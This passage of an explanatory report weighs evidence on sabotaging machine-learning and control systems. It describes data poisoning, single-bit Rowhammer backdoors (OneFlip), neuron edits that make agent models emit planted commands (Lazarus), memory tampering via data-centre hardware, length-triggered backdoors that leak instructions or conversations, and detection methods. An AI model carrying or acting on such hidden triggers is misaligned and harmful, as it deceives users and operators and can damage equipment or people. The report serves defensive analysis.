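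The team tried two defences during tuning. The simpler one, regularisation, penalises large gains. It reduced the peak amplification from 1.5 to 1.1 for the PID cruise control, from 2.5 to 1.5 for PID lane keeping and from 1.9 to 1 for LQR lane keeping, but the peak for the LQR cruise control stayed at 5.2. In LQR tuning the penalty affects only intermediate quantities, so the program can still arrive at dangerous gains. As the penalty grows, the PID gains approach zero. A controller with zero gains amplifies nothing, but it also doesn't control the car, so a manufacturer would have to check that the car still drives well.

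The other defence, robust optimisation, assumes that somebody may have changed the data by up to a stated amount. It looks for LQR gains that work well on the recorded data and keep the amplification below a chosen limit for every change up to that size. There are infinitely many such changes, but a theorem from control theory reduces them to one condition that a computer can check. In the cruise-control test, this removed the planted peak, and the controller otherwise responded much like an untampered one. The guarantee doesn't apply if the attacker changed the data by more than the engineers assumed.

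### How a model finds a crack

Structural health monitoring uses sensors on a bridge, rail or aircraft part to detect damage while the structure is in service. One approach measures vibration. A structure's natural frequency is proportional to the square root of its stiffness divided by its mass, so a crack that reduces a bridge's stiffness by 2 per cent lowers its frequency by about 1 per cent, for example from 2.00 to 1.98 sways a second. Temperature also changes stiffness, so a monitoring system has to distinguish its effects from those of a crack.

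Another approach sends waves through the material. Piezoelectric sensors on the surface convert voltage into vibration and vice versa, so one can send a pulse and the others can receive it. A defect reflects or disturbs part of the wave, and engineers can find the change by subtracting a recording of the undamaged structure from the new signal, as a laboratory at the Barcelona university UPC explains. If the wave travels at 5,000 metres per second, an echo that covers an extra 10 centimetres arrives 20 millionths of a second late. The delays at several sensors together indicate where the defect is. These waves are also sensitive to ageing in thin-walled parts, according to *Physics-Informed Single Atom Matching Pursuit* (Rodriguez, Ferrandiz and colleagues, 2026).

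A neural network can learn to estimate the position and size of a defect from such signals. *On the vulnerability of data-driven structural health monitoring models to adversarial attack* (Champneys, Green and Morales, 2021) had already examined how an attacker could deceive monitoring models that learn from data. With a backdoor, the attacker goes further and changes the model itself in advance.

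### The object on the plate

*SHM*, published by the French research institute CEA-List in June 2026, describes a backdoor in a model that uses piezoelectric sensors to look for defects in a metal plate. When the researchers placed a trigger object on the plate, the model could report a critical defect as harmless. CEA-List reports that the attack succeeded over 80 per cent of the time in physical tests and over 90 per cent of the time when the researchers added a trigger to the data digitally.

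The institute was still preparing a paper at the time. *Deceiving Defect Detection*, the team's slides from a September 2025 workshop in Paris, describes the earlier results in more detail. The network was trained on 1,810 simulated and 272 measured images made from the sensor signals. For each image, it estimated the defect's position and radius. An operator would not need to act on a defect with an estimated radius below 1 millimetre, so the attack was designed to push the estimate below that threshold.

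Digital triggers succeeded in 85.7 to 98.2 per cent of cases, but the physical object succeeded in only 51.8 per cent. An object on the plate disturbs the waves just as a defect does, and the two disturbances interact. The attack worked when the object and the defect were both far enough from the ring of sensors, and failed when one blocked the waves from reaching the other. According to the slides, an attacker who knows where to put the object could succeed much more often.

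CEA-List says the newer figures come from further work since the workshop, but does not explain the rise from 51.8 per cent to over 80 per cent. The team may have improved the attack or chosen better positions for the object. Until the paper is published, the higher figure is weaker evidence than a published experiment would be.

Before any tampering, the model's estimates of the radius were wrong by 1.51 millimetres on average, more than the 1-millimetre threshold. An untampered model would therefore probably classify some real defects as harmless too, so only the additional misses are due to the attack.

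On ordinary data, the tampered models located defects about as well as before, and their average error in the radius was between 1.54 and 2.06 millimetres. According to the slides, the loss of accuracy with the physical trigger was slight. A customer who had the untampered model could probably notice the largest increase in error, about a third, but a customer who received only the tampered model would have nothing to compare it with.

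The attacker also needed much more access than in the Lego experiment, where three bad recordings were enough. Every clean image had a poisoned counterpart, so half the training examples were poisoned. A supplier who trains the model could do that, but an outsider who contributes a few files could not.

### Seconds and months

In one simulated attack, the victim's car hit the car in front within about 15 seconds of the attacker's first braking, at a relative speed of about 19 kilometres per hour. Investigators would know at once that something had gone wrong. The car's recorded data might show its speed rising and falling by increasing amounts at a steady rhythm, and investigators could repeat the manoeuvre on a test track because the same controller would still be installed.

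A tampered crack detector causes harm only if a defect already exists, grows and goes unreported until the part fails. In an invented example, a crack with a radius of 2 millimetres that grows by 10 per cent a month takes about two years to reach 20 millimetres. During that time, reassuring reports may lead the operator to postpone a repair or keep running the machine at full load.

The delay also gives the operator more chances to find the crack, but the monthly inspections are not independent. The attack's success depends on the positions of the crack and the object, which don't change, so an object that hides the crack in January will probably hide it in February too, at least until the crack has grown enough to change the signals. If the inspections were independent and each had a 51.8 per cent chance of missing the crack, six in a row would all miss it only about 2 per cent of the time.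 The object does have to stay in place for months, and a maintenance worker may remove it.

By the time the part breaks, the object may be gone and the supplier may have replaced the model in an update. The stored reports will show no serious defect. Investigators would have a better chance of finding the cause if the operator had kept the raw sensor signals as well as the model's conclusions. They could then run the signals through a different model to see whether the crack was visible in them.

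### What an independent check would reveal

In the cruise-control crashes, the sensor measured the distance correctly but the controller responded wrongly, so a second distance sensor would not have prevented them. In Stuxnet's pressure attack, by contrast, malicious code on the controllers also falsified the readings. Another sensor could help against the lane-keeping attack, in which road patches mislead the camera, because a position estimate that does not depend on the lane markings would differ from the camera's.

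For cruise control, the car needs an independent system that can decide as well as measure, such as a separate emergency brake that acts when a collision is close. Software could also compare the car's behaviour with a physical model and raise an alarm when the distance to the next car swings more and more widely, but it would have to react within a few seconds. Burbano and colleagues think such detection could partly reduce the harm, but they left it for later work.

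A physics-based check on a monitoring model has more time, and whether it works depends on what the trigger looks like. Kim, Kim and Euom, in *Embedding Semantic Backdoors into Anomaly Detection Models in Industrial Control Systems*, used recordings from a water-treatment test plant where two flow meters normally rise and fall together. They trained a neural monitor to accept data in which one rose while the other fell. A few lines of separate software comparing the two meters could still detect the mismatch.

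*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports a backdoor attack on a model that predicts wear in aircraft engines. An unusually low reading from one temperature sensor made the model classify an engine as not faulty. In tests on a standard engine dataset, the attack succeeded in 94.9 per cent of cases on average, and the model's error on clean data hardly changed. A check for impossible values would probably miss the false reading, which was "unusual but not physically absurd". A second thermometer at the same point would expose it, unless the attacker could falsify that one too.

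Extra piezoelectric sensors on the metal plate would be of little use if their signals went to the same tampered model. A separate inspection, for example with a hand-held ultrasonic probe, would not depend on that model. Engineers could also analyse the existing signals by a different method. Rodriguez and colleagues locate damage using the physics of wave propagation. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Ultrasonic Guided Wave Full-Field Reconstruction and Damage Diagnosis*, by Casartelli, Lomazzi and colleagues, combines that physics with machine learning.

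The team's results suggest that comparing the signal with a recording of the bare, undamaged plate could work as a cross-check. The object disturbs the waves, so the comparison should show a change even while the tampered model reports a harmless defect. It would not show whether a crack or the object caused the change, but it would give a technician a reason to inspect the plate. Temperature changes would sometimes trigger false alarms, and an operator used to them might ignore a real one.

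## Altering a model after it has been trained

A model's weights can change after training, so a customer could supervise every step of that training and still end up with a sabotaged machine. A trained model is a file on a disk, and the computer that runs it works from a copy in memory. An attacker who can write to either one can alter the model without access to its training data. Researchers have done this by flipping a single bit in memory, by editing a few neurons in a stored file, and through the hardware that manages a data centre. Faulty processors can also corrupt a model's calculations by accident, without any error message. The evidence comes from experiments on real computers and from data centres in operation, and none of it involves a vehicle, a robot or an industrial plant.

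### How one bit can add a backdoor

A computer stores each weight as a series of ones and zeros, called bits. A bit flip changes one of them to the opposite value, so that binary 0101, which is 5, might become 1101, which is 13. Ordinary memory chips hold each bit as a small electric charge. The charges leak, so the chip refreshes them many times a second. If a program rapidly and repeatedly reads the same row of memory, the disturbance makes charges in neighbouring rows leak faster, and some bits flip before the next refresh. Security researchers call this Rowhammer. The program never writes to the neighbouring rows, so it can change data it has no permission to alter.

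Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, planted a backdoor in a model by flipping one bit. Earlier attacks of this kind needed tens or hundreds of flips, which are very hard to produce together. Their method, OneFlip, works on models that store each weight in 32 bits.

The effect of flipping a bit depends heavily on which bit it is. If a weight is 0.75, most of its 32 bits encode the digits, and flipping one of these changes the weight by at most 0.25. Eight other bits set the scale of the number. Flipping the most significant of them turns 0.75 into about 2.6 × 10³⁸, which makes the model useless. In OneFlip, the attacker looks for a bit whose effect lies between these extremes, then calculates a faint pattern that strongly activates the neuron whose output passes through the altered weight.

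Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network gives "stop" a score of 20 for a certain sign, and that one neuron adds to the "speed limit" score through a weight of 0.75. Flipping one bit doubles that weight to 1.5. The neuron's output is normally 0.2, so the flip raises its contribution from 0.15 to 0.3, which is too little to change the label. When the attacker's pattern is on the sign, the output is 20, and the flip raises the contribution from 15 to 30, which is enough to exceed the score for "stop". The label therefore changes only if the bit has flipped and the pattern is present.

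An acceptance test run before the flip could not have found this backdoor, because the backdoor did not exist yet. The model file on the disk never changes, just as fast16 did not change the copy of LS-DYNA on the disk.

Li and colleagues tested OneFlip on four kinds of network and four standard image collections, including one of traffic signs. On average, the attack succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by only 0.06 per cent. According to CISO2CISO, they demonstrated it on physical memory, including a 16-gigabyte Samsung module. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) reports that a related method, which works on models compressed to use fewer bits per weight, succeeded in 98.9 per cent of cases on average.

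Flipping a badly chosen bit makes the sabotage obvious. A University of Toronto team flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most large models. Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* reports that one flip cut a model's accuracy from 80 per cent to under 1 per cent. An operator would notice a drop that large almost immediately.

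### The access OneFlip requires

The OneFlip team's web page, *What Are the Prerequisites?*, lists four conditions for the attack. The attacker's program must run on the same physical computer as the model. That computer's memory must be vulnerable to Rowhammer, and the team says most modules of two common generations are. The attacker must know the model's structure and weights and have a few sample inputs. The attacker must also be able to give the altered model an input that contains the trigger.

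Li and colleagues concluded that "the practical risk remains low", because many companies keep their models secret and it may be difficult to get a program onto the right machine. In SecurityWeek's *OneFlip*, Qiang Zeng, who led the team, called the risk high for an attacker with moderate resources, since companies publish many models and cloud customers often share computers. The two judgements are compatible, because Zeng's assumes that the attacker can get the model and run a program on the right machine. These conditions are easier to meet in a shared data centre than in a car or a robot arm, whose computers seldom run programs for strangers.

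Later work gives another reason for caution about the success rates. Rowhammer usually flips several bits in a region of memory, and memory chips differ in which bits are weak. *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that OneFlip and similar designs do not account for all the extra flips, which can overwhelm the intended effect. A backdoor that works on one device may therefore fail on another. But *ROBBIN* aims to design attacks around a particular device's weaknesses, so this obstacle may not last.

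An attacker with complete control of the host computer could replace the whole model and would not need OneFlip. In 2026 two teams gained that control by using bit flips on Nvidia graphics cards, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). The attack required a memory protection to be off, as it is by default.

### The car crash that nobody tested

SecurityWeek ran a headline saying that OneFlip could "make vehicles crash". Johnivan (2025), in *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable*, added medical devices. The crash scenario came from the researchers themselves. Their web page, which a forum reposted as *One tiny flip can open a dangerous back door in AI*, describes a car that misreads a stop sign and hits people.

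The experiments measured how networks labeled images. They support the claim that one flipped bit can make a network misread an image of a traffic sign that contains a digital trigger, but they do not show that the trigger would work on a real sign. Visual triggers worked much less well on Guo and colleagues' physical robot arm than in simulation. Johnivan notes that nobody has seen OneFlip used in a real attack.

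### Seven neurons in an agent

An attacker who can change the stored file can make larger and more precise alterations. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind called Lazarus. (Yuchen Zeng works at Microsoft and is not the Qiang Zeng of OneFlip.) The researchers edited language models that act as agents, meaning that other software carries out the commands the model writes. The attacker needs write access to the weights, which an intruder could get through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, according to Help Net Security.

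A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible token, and the neurons in its last layer help set those scores. Some of these neurons are dormant, meaning here that switching them off barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. Lazarus assigns one dormant neuron to each token of a command. The attacker rewrites the neuron's weights so that its output stays near zero until the trigger and the earlier tokens of the command have appeared. The neuron then raises the score of its own token above all the others.

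A seven-token command therefore takes about seven neurons. This doesn't limit the damage much, because a very short command can download and run a long program. The trigger can be a phrase in the user's request or something the agent comes across while working, such as the name of a particular server.

The researchers edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of the language model Nemotron-Terminal-8B. They needed only 23 recorded examples, seven of which contained the trigger. The edited model then predicted the whole planted command in at least 98.8 per cent of new sessions with the trigger. It never did so in 2,169 sessions without it, which by the rule of three puts the rate of accidental activation below about 0.14 per cent.

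The results don't fully support the abstract's claim that two larger models are "equally vulnerable". For one of them, Qwen3.6-27B, the attack succeeded 51 per cent of the time with 23 examples and 83.7 per cent with 2,393. Agent programs also require different command formats. When Zeng and colleagues tried one edit of Qwen on three agent programs, the model predicted a correctly formatted command in 26 to 75 per cent of cases, so an attacker benefits from knowing which program the victim uses.

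These rates come from recorded sessions. The researchers gave the model the preceding text, including the earlier tokens of the command, and checked whether it predicted the next token. An agent that works freely has to produce the whole command itself, and Zeng and colleagues say that more tests of freely working agents are needed. TechRadar describes one live demonstration in which an agent with ten edited neurons repaired a web server normally for three turns. When it met a "connection refused" error, it told the computer to download and run an outside script.

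### What the benchmarks could have shown

Zeng and colleagues describe the backdoor as invisible to benchmarks. The edited versions of Qwen scored 0 to 4.2 percentage points below the original on the first attempt at two sets of mathematics problems. The original completed 41 of 88 practical computer tasks, and each edited version completed 37.

A difference of four tasks could easily be chance. With 88 tasks and one attempt at each, two equally good models would often differ by six or seven. The test therefore doesn't show whether the edit did any harm. A buyer would know even less, because he would probably have no score for the original model on the same tasks.

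In February 2026, Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whether anyone could plant a backdoor without retraining, and the agent found the central idea. People without much expertise might therefore be able to develop such attacks with an agent's help. Microsoft has seen no attacker use Lazarus, but in 2023 the company Mithril Security publicly demonstrated something fairly close to a real supply-chain attack. It edited a language model to output one chosen falsehood, uploaded the model to Hugging Face, and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

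### Finding the edit without the original

The research paper reports detection and false-alarm rates, but Microsoft's blog post recommended AI agents as auditors without giving those rates or any costs. Kirkwood, the Exabeam security chief, fairly criticized this omission in ITPro. Zeng and colleagues asked two AI models to inspect 114 edited models and 103 clean ones, without the original of each for comparison. They also built a simpler detector that looks for neurons whose weights have unusual sizes or directions, and tested it on a smaller set.

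| Inspector | Edited models flagged | Edited models not flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 (72.8%) | 31 without a verdict | 1 of 103 (1.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 (56.1%) | 47 judged clean, 3 without a verdict | 2 of 103 (1.9%) |
| Detector based on weight patterns | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 judged clean | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |

Astra's low false-alarm rate overstates its accuracy, because it reached no verdict on the other 102 clean models. A buyer who got "undetermined" would learn little. Opus gave clear answers but labeled 47 edited models as clean.

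The weight-pattern detector caught the most, but it was tested on only 31 clean models, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 25 per cent. At the measured rate of 9.7 per cent, a site that scanned 10,000 clean uploads would have to investigate almost a thousand of them.

Kirkwood also argued that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner will catch an attacker who designs around it. This objection still stands, because all the edited models were variants of three originals, altered by one family of methods, and two of the detector's features measure properties that the basic Lazarus method sets by design. An attacker who knew how the detector worked could try to avoid producing those patterns.

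### Finding the edit with the original

Papailiopoulos considers comparison with the original weights necessary for reliable detection. This is simple if the buyer expects an exact copy. A computer calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole file, and checks it against the one the developer published. Changing even one bit gives a different hash. The buyer doesn't need to know what any weight means or what the trigger might be, and hashing even a very large file takes only minutes.

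Many buyers don't run an exact copy of the original model. If they have fine-tuned or compressed it, almost every weight differs, and so does the hash. They can still check how the changes are distributed, because legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons. If most neurons' weights had changed by around 1 per cent and those of seven neurons by 300 per cent (the figures are invented), an engineer would have reason to investigate. But an attacker who fine-tunes a model on poisoned data also changes the weights broadly, so this check could miss the attack.

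Both checks depend on a trustworthy original. An intruder who replaces the model and its published hash defeats the comparison. A digital signature from the developer makes this harder. Zeng and colleagues stress that a signature shows who signed the model and whether it has changed since, but not whether the model is safe. They also recommend further checks after delivery.

A check of the stored file would miss OneFlip, because the altered bit is in memory. The operator would have to compare the weights in memory with the originals repeatedly, since a bit can flip just after a comparison. Many servers use error-correcting memory, which repairs a single flipped bit but can fail to correct several flips close together.

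### Through the data centre's hardware

Anyone who can write directly to a server's memory can change many weights at once without Rowhammer. The security company Eclypsium did this in October 2026 on an Nvidia computing platform, according to Scripps News. In one test, the altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a user with chest pain got advice to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

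The attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches the server's data processing unit or its baseboard management controller. The first is a small computer that handles the server's network traffic, encryption and security, and the second lets staff manage the server remotely. Certain security settings must also be off. An attacker with access to the data processing unit can read and change the server's memory, and Eclypsium says the attack takes less than a minute. Lyakhov, a researcher at the company, had already described in *bootkit in front of a bootkit* how to bypass that unit's start-up protection and attack the host server's memory from there.

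Nvidia said it had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effect depends on how operators configure them. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security specialist who reviewed the findings for CNN, saw no reason to doubt them but considered the attacks fundamentally the same as others that use direct access to memory. The demonstration is good evidence that a known kind of attack can change a model's answers, but nobody surveyed data centres' settings, so it is weak evidence of how many are exposed.

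The chest-pain test comes closest to bodily harm because a patient who followed the advice might die, though no patient was involved. An operator who hashed the stored model afterwards would have found nothing wrong.

### Chips that miscalculate

A processor can corrupt a model's work without any attacker. Silent data corruption occurs when hardware returns a wrong result and reports no error. The cause may be a manufacturing defect or wear, and the fault may appear only with certain numbers or at certain temperatures. In the factory with the robot arm, a defective chip might multiply correctly for every image in the acceptance test but incorrectly for the values that a striped jacket produces. The stripes would then have the same effect as a planted trigger.

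Large operators have measured how common such chips are. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines at Google. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023) surveyed more than a million processors at Alibaba and found the problem in about 3.6 of every 10,000. Both figures count only the faults that the operators' tests caught.

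In one of the Google cases, a processor core encrypted data incorrectly but made the matching error when decrypting it. A check on the same core therefore passed, but decrypting the data on any other machine produced gibberish. Repeating the calculation on a second computer exposes this kind of fault, but fast16 could defeat that check by infecting the whole site.

Training a large language model keeps thousands of processors busy for weeks, so some of them are likely to be faulty. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes six of 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training to silent data corruption. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained computers that a cloud operator had taken out of service for such faults, ran the same training on them and on healthy computers, and compared the results step by step. Most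 of the errors were small, but the models could still end up with different weights, and in some cases the training error suddenly jumped.

A fault during training is harder to trace than one in a running model, because the finished weights contain its effects and there is no correct original to compare them with. An auditor who repeats the training and gets different weights cannot tell from the difference alone whether a chip failed or somebody interfered. The different weights may be no worse, and the study did not show that such faults produce a dangerous model.

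### Accident or tampering

Suppose a machine injures somebody because one bit flipped in the memory holding its model's weights. The flipped bit looks the same whether a worn memory cell, radiation or a Rowhammer attack changed it. When technicians restart the computer, it reloads the weights from the disk and the machine works again. The file's hash is correct, and the reloaded model labels the recorded camera images correctly. An investigator would reasonably suspect a temporary hardware fault, which is far more common than an attack.

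She could learn more from the position of the flipped bit if someone had saved the memory's contents before the restart. Suppose one bit in 100,000 is suitable for a backdoor (an invented figure). A random flip lands on a suitable bit once in 100,000 times, while an attacker chooses one every time. Even if accidental flips were a thousand times as common as attacks, a flip in a suitable bit would be about 100 times as likely to be an attack as an accident. A strange pattern in the recorded images that affected the model only when the bit was flipped would be further evidence of an attack. This reasoning doesn't work for a saboteur who flips bits at random to make the machine unreliable, because his flips would be distributed like accidental ones.

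Memory also has weak cells that flip repeatedly by accident, and these are often the cells that Rowhammer can flip. An investigator who finds a weak cell at the right address therefore can't tell from that alone whether the cause was an accident or an attack. Records of which other programs were running on the computer at the time might help her decide, if the operator kept them.

### The steps that remain

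None of these studies produced physical damage. To crash a car with OneFlip, an attacker would have to get a program onto the car's computer, find vulnerable memory, and flip the right bit without harmful extra flips. The attacker would also need a trigger that still works when captured by a camera, and the misread sign would still have to lead to a collision.

Eclypsium's method could alter a model that gives advice about machinery, but an engineer would have to believe the harmful advice and act on it before it caused damage. If the model controls equipment from a data centre, no one has to be persuaded, though the equipment's own limits and safety devices may still block a dangerous command.

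To cause physical damage, Lazarus mostly lacks access to operational technology. An agent that can only edit office files can steal or delete data, but it cannot open a valve. To damage a pumping station, it would need a network route to the controllers and permission to change them, and the planted command, or the program that command downloads, would have to suit that equipment. An agent that writes control software needs less access, because engineers may install its code on the controllers for it.

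## Poisoned general-purpose models and the control software they write

An engineer who uses a language model to write control software can install the model's mistakes on a controller, even after reading and testing the program. The model needs no connection to the plant. If somebody poisoned the model's training data, one of those mistakes could be deliberate. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this attack on real language models, but only in software, and there is no confirmed case of such a flaw damaging equipment.

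Much industrial machinery runs on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that repeat a cycle, called a scan, many times a second. In each scan, the controller reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. Suppose a pump must stop if its cooling water fails for five seconds. The program starts a timer when the flow sensor reads zero and resets it whenever the sensor registers flow. In the acceptance test, a technician shuts off the water and the pump stops five seconds later. In service, the water fails while a worn sensor intermittently registers flow that isn't there, so the timer keeps resetting and the pump overheats. A tired programmer could easily write this program, and a language model could write it whether or not anyone had tampered with its training.

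### 250 documents

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker can try to get text into the pretraining data without breaking into anything. Earlier researchers usually assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent.

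Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

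The planted behaviour was harmless. When a trigger phrase appeared, the model was supposed to produce gibberish, which the team could measure without further training. They measured perplexity, which is higher when each token is harder to predict from the text before it. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while their text remained coherent without the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents.

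The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them had 420,000. Dividing that number by the total amount of text gives the poisoned share. The last column shows how many documents the attacker would have needed under the old assumption that 0.1 per cent of the text must be poisoned.

| Model | Training text | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
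| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Because an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed percentage of the training data, a larger model takes no more work to poison, but its developer has more text to check. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 30 per cent chance of seeing at least one poisoned document in the smallest model's data, but only a 1.6 per cent chance in the largest model's, assuming all documents are about as long as the poisoned ones. An automatic filter could easily catch pages of gibberish, but code that resets a timer incorrectly would be much harder to catch.

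Two further experiments support the finding. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), another fine-tuning study, notes that small numbers of poisoned examples were often enough in earlier work too.

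According to Anthropic's own account of the research, an attacker's main obstacle is usually getting any chosen text into the training data, not the number of documents required. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

### Larger models and harder tasks

Banerjee and Aarne go beyond the experiment when they take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models "of any size". The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues.

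A bigger gap is the complexity of the behaviour. To sabotage the pump, a model would have to recognise the intended victim, write a program that mostly works and include a flaw that survives testing, none of which is needed to produce gibberish. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to backdoor code than to plant gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly objects that the result does not prove 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

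Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters that act as agents, and tracks the backdoor through three later stages of training. Its experiments with the lowest shares of poisoned data used one training run each, so chance may have affected those results. The models are also smaller than the largest one from 2025, so the results don't show whether the fixed number holds at greater scale.

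The paper gives two success rates, one for a single attempt and one for at least one success in 32 attempts. The second can be much higher. If a planted behaviour appeared in 5 per cent of single attempts (an invented figure), it would appear at least once in 32 independent attempts about 81 per cent of the time. The higher figure would overstate the danger to an engineer who asks for one program and installs it.

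### A trigger made of length

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted a language-model backdoor that responds to the length of the input, so it needs no trigger phrase. Transformers process many tokens at once, so they need a separate signal for each token's position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". A model can learn from those signals that an input is long.

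The attacker supplies part of the fine-tuning data. In the poisoned examples, ordinary text of the chosen length is paired with the wrong answer. Wen and colleagues tested this mainly on models that sort news articles by topic. With only 90 poisoned examples, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to an average of 91 per cent of inputs of the trigger length.

One experiment shows particularly clearly that wording did not trigger the backdoor, which was meant to activate at 90 tokens. The team took articles of 30 to 60 tokens and changed their position numbers but not their words. When they shifted all the position numbers by the same amount, the model chose the attacker's label for 24.2 per cent of articles, about its normal share. When they doubled the spacing between positions, the figure rose to 81.7 per cent, and when they tripled it, to 100 per cent.

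In this experiment, unlike the Lego one, the team added 100 long articles with correct labels, which contradicted the planted association. The backdoor that activated above a minimum length still succeeded 94.9 per cent of the time.

In a separate test, Wen and colleagues planted a length-triggered backdoor that made a model reveal its confidential instructions, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model sorted articles with 91.55 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.68 per cent for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so its accuracy on the new task did not reveal the backdoor. The backdoor planted with 90 examples produced a different behaviour and might not survive retraining equally well.

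Length would be a convenient trigger for a backdoor in a model that writes control software. An engineer might test the model on short programs and then give it the full code for a plant. As with fast16, the victim would supply the trigger. In one simulated test, conversation length alone activated a backdoor that tried to send out the conversation history. It succeeded in 1 per cent of conversations below 500 tokens and 75 per cent of those above 700.

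A length-triggered attack on control software is plausible but has not been demonstrated, since Wen and colleagues did not plant flaws in code. They also stress that such backdoors can in principle be detected. A tester who suspects one can give the model the same task at different lengths and compare the answers.

### The evidence about DeepSeek R1

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) is the first-hand account of the DeepSeek R1 incident, which Banerjee and Aarne cite as a real attack. Pliny had published a collection of jailbreaks, prompts that get models past their safety restrictions, on the code-sharing site GitHub. In late January 2025, a prompt that mentioned Pliny and told R1 to free itself got past the model's restrictions, even without an internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1's training data had included the collection.

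R1 had no connection, so it could not have looked up the text when it received the prompt, but that does not show that the collection caused the behaviour. R1 might have learned about Pliny from social media or news reports, or it might have obeyed almost any prompt of this kind. Searching the training data for Pliny's text or replacing Pliny's name with an invented one would help distinguish these explanations, but the account describes neither check. Figueroa and Pliny also point to a July 2024 prediction that poisoned text would take about six months to affect new models. The timing fits, but it would also fit an ordinary weakness in a newly released model.

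In a similar case, Pliny got past the restrictions of Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with text placed online months earlier. Some observers called this data poisoning, according to the technology site The Stack. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, instead classified it as indirect prompt injection because the model had fetched the text through its search tool.

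Pliny's text could plausibly have influenced R1 through training, but nobody has publicly established that it did. Although the incident happened outside a laboratory, it is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments by Souly and colleagues, who knew exactly what text their models had trained on and could compare different amounts of poison.

### A coding model that chooses its victims

Banerjee and Aarne begin *AI Integrity* with a hypothetical attack in late 2028, when AI writes about 95 per cent of new code at leading American technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers break into an AI company through its employees' accounts and learn how it filters training data. They then flood public code repositories with text designed to pass the filters. The next model writes sound code for most users but adds subtle security flaws when its input contains signs of an American target,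 such as naming habits typical of federal contractors. The officers keep the flaws rare enough to look like normal errors in AI-written code, and use them to break into banks, military systems and industrial controllers. The company discovers the backdoor nine months after release, and by then nobody can separate the safe code from the poisoned.

The evidence for the individual links varies a great deal.

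| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Companies use large amounts of AI-written code | Demonstrated | Major technology companies had already reported 25 to 30 per cent of new code when Banerjee and Aarne wrote |
| Attackers learn how a company filters its data | Plausible | It would take a familiar kind of break-in |
| Their text enters the training data | Plausible | Models train on public code, but the cause of the DeepSeek R1 incident is unproven |
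| A few hundred documents plant a backdoor | Demonstrated, for gibberish | Souly and colleagues did this in models of up to 13 billion parameters |
| The model adds subtle flaws only for chosen targets | Plausible | Backdoors can depend on context, but this behaviour is much more complex than gibberish |
| The backdoor survives later training | Plausible | The length-triggered backdoor partly survived one round of fine-tuning |
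| The flaws pass review and testing | Plausible | AI-written code already contains many accidental errors |
| Attackers use them to damage equipment across a country | Speculative | None of these experiments reached physical equipment |

Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning public data a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker cannot tell which documents a developer will select. In their scenario, the break-in at the AI company partly solves this problem, but it also makes the attack much harder than publishing 250 web pages.

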